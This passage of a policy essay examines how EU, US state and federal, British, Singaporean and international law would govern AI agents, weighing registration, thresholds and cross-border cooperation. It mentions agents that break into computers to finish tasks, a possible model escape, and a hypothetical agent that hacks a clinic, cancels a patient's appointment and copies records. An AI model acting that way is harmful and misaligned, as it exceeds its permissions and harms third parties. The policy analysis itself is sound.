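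In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives marketplaces duties beyond those in the table. A service that hosts other people's material must let users report illegal content and must give reasons when it removes something. Platforms must also hear complaints about their decisions, unless they have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of at most €10 million. If ClawHub counts as a platform under this law, its publishers in the EU may already be entitled to an explanation when it removes a skill, but the foundation that runs it may be small enough to be exempt from hearing complaints.

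### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The bills would affect agents mostly through the models inside them. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so a regulator could refuse one that tended to break into computers to finish a task. That would help every later deployer, but a deployer could still put an approved model into an agent with excessive permissions.

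The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have the most direct effect. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice signs of an escape that the company had missed. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

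The AI Agent Accountability Act, the separate bill on hacking, would apply to operators as well as developers. But none of the four bills is mainly about how agents from different companies interact.

### The case for going further

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, brought together 40 experts in Paris in 2026 to discuss this gap. The foundation's *New Memo*, which summarises what followed, calls for standard agent identities and registries, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Current laws cover parts of this list for large developers, but they do much less about identity or about containing a problem that spreads between operators.

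**Compulsory registration** would identify who deployed an agent. A deployer would have to register before its agent could sign contracts, move money or publish under its own name. The entry would give the deployer's legal name and an emergency contact, and the agent would carry a number linked to that entry. Voluntary schemes such as the Agent Name Service already supply much of the technology, but only a law can require a reluctant deployer to use it. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare registration to the tracking systems that show a ship's position and ownership.

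**Duties on infrastructure operators** would be easier to enforce because there are fewer operators. ClawHub alone may have tens of thousands of publishers, but a few dozen registries, marketplaces and identity services might serve most agents. A law could require these operators to verify publishers of high-risk tools, keep records, warn users when withdrawing a tool, and staff an emergency contact. Reid and colleagues expect that agents may eventually build some of this infrastructure themselves, in which case the duties should fall on whoever hosts it.

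Thresholds would determine which groups of agents need official oversight. The EU's threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, and New York's is based on a developer's revenue. Neither measures how much agents interact. A threshold based on the number of agents per deployer would work only slightly better. If it were set at 1,000 agents and 100 deployers each ran 900 in the same market, none of them would be covered, even though 90,000 agents would be trading with one another. A deployer with 1,800 agents could also divide them between two companies to stay below the threshold.

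It would be better to apply the threshold to the shared service. A marketplace or registry with more than, say, 10,000 agents using it each month would have to arrange joint tests and monitor for warning signs such as synchronised prices, however many deployers those agents had. The number is a guess, and a regulator should revise it as evidence accumulates.

### Objections to compulsory rules

Fixed costs burden small deployers much more than large ones. A registration requirement with a 20-hour safety review at $50 an hour would cost $1,000. Spread over the more than ten million people who have set up Muse, that would cost Meta about a hundredth of a cent per person, while a hobbyist would pay the full amount for one agent. Registration without a review can be much cheaper. The United States charges recreational drone owners $5 to register for three years and exempts drones that weigh less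 than 250 grams. A similar exemption could cover personal agents that only read web pages or make small purchases.

A compulsory register would also hold information that people might prefer to keep private, and they could not opt out. In 2007, South Korea began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on large websites. Hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company in 2011, and the constitutional court struck down the rule the following year. The court noted that users had moved to foreign sites. A register of agents should therefore hold as little as possible about private individuals, and pseudonymous credentials could replace names for most personal uses.

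Critics also argue that early rules discourage useful products and soon become outdated. The EU's postponement supports their argument, because lawmakers had set deadlines for high-risk systems before the technical standards were ready. But unclear law can also discourage deployment. In its additional questions, the ICO asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or prevented companies' deployment of agents. Clear rules might help such companies if regulators can update the technical details without a new statute.

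The most serious objection is that criminals won't register. Suppose that 1,000 of a million agents are malicious, and that 90% of the honest agents register but none of the malicious ones do. The unregistered group then contains 99,900 honest agents and 1,000 malicious ones. About 1% of unregistered agents are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all agents, so websites would have good reason to check unregistered agents more carefully. But a website that blocked them all would turn away almost 100 honest agents for every malicious one.

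These objections are stronger against a universal register than against narrower rules. Governments should probably start with infrastructure operators, then require registration from businesses whose agents sign contracts or handle other people's money. Hobbyists could be exempt until their agents do the same on a large scale.

### An agent that crosses borders

A harder case is an agent that nobody in the victim's country developed, deployed or hosted. Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, and a hobbyist in Canada uses it to build a personal agent that runs on a rented server in Brazil. The hobbyist asks the agent to find an early medical appointment for a relative abroad. The agent breaks into a clinic's booking system, cancels another patient's appointment and copies some records. How much the rules help depends on where the clinic is.

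If the clinic is in France, the AI Act may apply to the Chinese developer. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, and releasing a model for free does not exempt it from the systemic-risk rules. The Commission could fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model in Europe, but the hobbyist's copy would keep working. The Act's duties for deployers don't apply to the hobbyist, who was using the agent for a personal purpose.

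If the clinic is in California, New York or Illinois, the state's law applies only to a large enough developer, and the state would struggle to collect a fine in China. Incident reporting would not help much either, because a developer that publishes the weights may never learn of the break-in, whereas one that runs its own model can see what customers do with it. Illinois's audits would be more useful, because auditors could check how the developer tested the model before release.

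If the clinic is in Singapore, nobody in the case had to follow the framework's advice, though it is sensible. Prosecutors would have to use the country's hacking law, which covers attacks from abroad on computers in Singapore.

If the clinic is in Britain, data protection law applies first to the clinic itself, which would normally have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours and could be fined if its security was poor. The ICO would have more trouble acting against the hobbyist, because British data protection law reaches people abroad mainly when they offer goods or services to people in Britain or monitor their behaviour. Even a foreign company can resist for years. The ICO fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI about £7.5 million in 2022, and three years later they were still disputing in tribunals whether British law applied.

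The federal proposals would do little better. The MONITOR Act would rightly apply before a model's release, since nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, but a Chinese company does not need American approval to publish one in China. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give an American clinic a claim against the developer, though the clinic might never collect damages.

Compulsory registration in France would not bind a hobbyist in Canada. A Brazilian law requiring hosts to identify their customers would be the most useful of the possible new rules in this case, because it could help investigators find the hobbyist. In all these places, the main remedy would be ordinary hacking or negligence law, though a hacking prosecution could fail over intent, as one might in the Australian fitness-class case.

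### What countries already do together

The most practical international agreement for the clinic is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, although it was not written for AI. About 80 countries have joined, including France, Canada and Brazil. Each must keep a contact point open day and night, and each can ask another to preserve computer records before someone deletes them. French police could ask Brazil to preserve the server's logs and then Canada for help with the hobbyist, though obtaining the records often takes months. China has not joined, so the convention would not help with the developer.

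International cooperation on AI is mostly voluntary or general. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of commitments for developers that the OECD helps to monitor. They say new versions would need principles for interacting agents. Singapore works with other countries through its AI Safety Institute and leads a working group on AI governance in Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, national rules are multiplying. China's cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued rules for agents on May 8, 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2026).

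Shipping offers a model for countries that cannot agree on one regulator. Shipowners often register in countries with lax rules, so ports inspect foreign ships against shared international standards and can detain those that fail. Countries could likewise agree on minimum requirements for agent registers and let their marketplaces and payment companies refuse agents from registers that fall short. This would work for agents that trade, but the agent that broke into the clinic never presented credentials, so French police would still need Brazil's help.
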